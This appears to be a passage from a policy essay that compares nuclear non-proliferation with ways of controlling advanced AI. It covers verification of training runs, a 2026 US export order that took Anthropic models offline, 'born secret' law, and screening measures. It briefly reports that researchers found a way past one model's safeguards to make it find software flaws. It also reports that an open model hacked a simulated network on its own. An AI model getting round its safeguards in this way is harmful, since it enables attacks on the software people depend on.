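To see what the two numbers meant, suppose that 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit.

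| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

Inspectors would do better than this by visiting the most suspicious sites first, but a few inspections would still be much more likely to detect a series of tests than a single test. That was tolerable for nuclear weapons, because one undetected test would rarely have changed the balance between two large arsenals. It is a serious weakness for AI, because one hidden training run yields a finished model, and discovering the run afterwards does not remove copies of the model.

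Opinions differ on whether technology or politics is the main obstacle to verifying limits on AI. Center for Humane Technology's *We need AI treaties* argues that nuclear limits became possible when engineers built the tools to verify them, and calls for similar tools for AI. Panda thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, although limited technology also mattered, and expects the same for AI. The dispute of 1963 supports both views. Better seismology would have reduced the need for inspections, but governments that trusted each other a little more could have agreed on five.

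Little of the technical work needed to verify AI treaties has been done. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as tiny and short of money and skilled people, and it found essentially no community working on the problem in mainland China. It adds that verification equipment must not give foreign hackers a new way in. The tools would take years to develop and a political opening might last only months, which is a reason to begin now.

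Daley's scheme also depends on neither side expecting to win outright. If the side that is ahead thinks a small advantage will grow into a lasting monopoly, it gains nothing by giving its rival warning. Even if the scheme worked well between states, it would do little directly about small groups, which have no large training runs to declare.

### Eighteen days in June

A supplier can refuse to provide a technology without the other side's agreement. In nuclear trade, this works when the supplier can withhold the goods and the buyer can't get them elsewhere. In June 2026 the US government used this method to restrict access to a finished AI model. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described this as the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI.

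Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was sold to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

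According to Reuters, cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), the risk given in the letter setting out the order was misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, and Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its foreign partners.

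The order's legal basis was new. It assumed that remote use of software is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had taken the opposite view in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The department invoked its powers over emerging technologies and over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence, but applied them to every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic Export Controls Directive* notes that such private letters usually concern shipments linked to weapons of mass destruction, and that the breadth of this one had no precedent.

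The episode showed that a supplier can withhold AI. The government cut off a closed model worldwide within hours, far faster than it could stop shipments of uranium. But the users had other suppliers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot in Beijing. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and its tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, not the most difficult things Mythos 5 could do. The order might have preserved a lead in those abilities, but only until Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests five months later.

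Nationality was also a poor way to choose whom to exclude. The rule barred a French hospital but not an American criminal. A foreign intelligence service could have tried to get in through an American front company, just as the distillers used thousands of fraudulent accounts. The settlement relied on a better-targeted control, a new filter trained by Anthropic that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, whoever uses it. However, the filter also refuses harmless requests more often.

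Anthropic objected to the order, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Such a power over American companies would not stop Moonshot from publishing.

### Could a model's answer be "born secret"?

The "born secret" rule of the US Atomic Energy Act can already restrict dangerous information even if nobody stole it. Zhang and Henderson conclude in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this rule may well cover what an AI model writes, even if the model has only combined public sources.

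Their main precedent is the case over Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. A judge temporarily barred the magazine from publishing it, and the government dropped the case in 1979. The government had argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had disclosed together before, and a capable model combines ideas in much the same way. Because the case ended early, no higher court decided whether the rule was compatible with freedom of speech.

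The consequences would differ between closed and open-weight models. A developer can filter a closed model's answers, so perhaps only a forbidden answer would be secret. If anyone could extract the information from published weights, the weights themselves might be secret, and publishing them might be a crime. The developer would be punishable only if it intended to harm the United States or had reason to believe that somebody would use the information to do so. Zhang and Henderson think a company's own warnings about nuclear risk could be used as evidence of this. That would be unfortunate, because it would encourage companies to keep quiet about what they find.

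The rule is a poor fit for AI because it covers nuclear information, while the most pressing concerns are hacking and biology. Even for nuclear weapons, information is the least useful kind of help, since a group with a good bomb design still needs fissile material. The rule also wouldn't bind a foreign developer with no business in the United States. Zhang and Henderson end by asking whether restricting information is the right approach, and suggest that governments might do better to intervene later, after people have the information but before they cause harm.

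Companies can also agree to keep a subject closed without such a law. In December 2026 Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. Martin reports that this followed accounts of pressure from the National Security Agency, after AI companies had made discoveries that affected encryption systems in use. Szilárd asked physicists for similar restraint in 1939 but had little success, because one group that kept publishing was enough to defeat it. Silence about encryption may still be worthwhile if it lasts until organisations have replaced the weak systems.

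### Rogue actors as the target

The most developed plan for keeping dangerous AI from small groups is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They do not expect to keep AI from the great powers, which they would restrain by the threat of sabotage. They reserve non-proliferation for what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They argue that every government has an interest in keeping weapons from such people, and they propose three measures for doing so.

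- Governments would know where advanced chips are, by tracking shipments and building location checks into the chips, and would stop smugglers from supplying rogue actors.
- Developers would protect the weights of their most capable models as governments protect other sensitive information.
- AI companies would screen how people use their models and refuse dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse to make the DNA of known pathogens.

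This division of targets is sensible, but the plan emphasises chips by analogy with uranium, and controlling chips is a poor way to stop a small group. A terrorist needs only a few dozen rented chips to run a published model. Protecting weights and screening customers suit this purpose better, but both fail once another developer publishes a comparable model. The plan therefore depends on governments agreeing about publication. Hendrycks and colleagues rightly class coordination between countries among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear technical solution.

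The table compares the main measures by target.

| Measure | Against a rival state | Against a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Checking large training runs | Gives warning if both sides want it | No direct effect |
| Controlling chips | Delays it by months or years | Little effect once somebody publishes a model |
| Protecting weights | Works only if it can stop a major intelligence service | Works until somebody publishes a comparable model |
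| Screening users of closed models | Weak, since a state can train its own | Works until somebody publishes a comparable model |
| Agreeing not to publish dangerous weights | Little effect on what it can build itself | Strong if every capable country joins |
| Strengthening defences | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage, whichever model the attacker uses |

### The case against nuclear models

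Horowitz and Kahn would rather start from institutions such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, which set common rules for technologies that almost every country uses, than from nuclear ones. They argue that the nuclear system rests on a worldwide consensus about a uniquely destructive weapon, and that there is no such consensus about AI. They also argue that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical work.

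Standards would help with the many companies that want customers and a good reputation, but they would not restrain a gang that wants neither, which is the problem Hendrycks and colleagues set out to solve. When Horowitz and Kahn wrote in June 2025, they could reasonably call it uncertain whether AI gave low-skilled people dangerous help with weapons of mass destruction. That is still uncertain for biology, but AISI has since watched a model that anyone can download hack into a simulated company network by itself. An international standard could require models to be tested before publication, but somebody would have to enforce it on companies that would rather not comply, and it would then begin to resemble the nuclear controls that Horowitz and Kahn reject.

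Klyman and Piliero propose restricting what states do with AI rather than which states have it. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but limited dangerous manoeuvres and warned each other of them. States could give similar notice of AI accidents or large training runs. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, although American officials later accused China of breaking the promise.

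Rules of behaviour suit rival states, which can retaliate if the other side cheats, but not small groups, which don't sign agreements. One of Klyman and Piliero's examples, the Outer Space Treaty, could offer a way to deal with small groups through states. It makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Under a similar rule for AI, the Chinese government would be responsible for harm that criminals did with a Chinese company's model, so it would have a reason to examine models before they were published. However, the victim would first have to show which model the criminals had used, which is difficult when they can alter it and run it privately.

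Klyman and Piliero also want rivals to share safety technology. The United States gave the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Sharing may be harder with more complex technology. In research that Hatz summarises, Ding finds that sharing complex nuclear safety measures required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This is the same difficulty Daley describes, and it arises even when each side wants the other to be safer.

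Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and objects especially to treating AI as a new Manhattan Project. But Gibbons also wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and gaining time is much of what nuclear controls achieved. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider governing AI at home more urgent than international frameworks. People who favour a treaty can accept that priority, because a government cannot promise others that its companies will withhold dangerous weights unless it has the legal power to make them. The June order showed how unsettled American law on this still was.

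### Restriction or resilience

Some critics would put less effort into slowing the spread of a capability and more into *resilience*, or building better defences before the capability arrives. This is practical because open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which gives defenders what AISI calls "advance notice" of abilities that everyone will soon have. The fixes they make in that time protect against all attackers, foreign or domestic, whatever model they use.

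Supporters of restriction can answer that defence is slow where it matters most, as in hospitals and against new diseases. Without some restriction, defenders would have no advance notice, because attackers would get each new model on the same day. This is a strong argument for keeping the most dangerous models closed at first, but a weaker one for broad export controls, which also keep defenders from using them. Between 12 and 26 June, even the American organisations that Anthropic had chosen to protect important systems could not use Mythos 5, though they still had older models. They lost two of the roughly 21 weeks between its release and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

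Restriction and resilience therefore support each other only if the restriction gives defenders early access. Horowitz and Kahn similarly point out that a government that gains time through export controls still has to decide how to use it. For hacking, the obvious use is to repair the systems that would take longest to fix.

In biology, screening DNA orders is one downstream measure that would satisfy both camps. Someone with instructions for making a virus from its genetic sequence still needs the DNA, and a small group would probably have to order it. A supplier that screens orders can refuse, whichever model wrote the instructions. Of the measures considered here, this is the closest to controlling fissile material, because it withholds a physical ingredient instead of information. It also shares the weakness of nuclear export controls, since a single supplier that does not screen may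 be enough to defeat it, and a government with its own laboratories can make the DNA itself.
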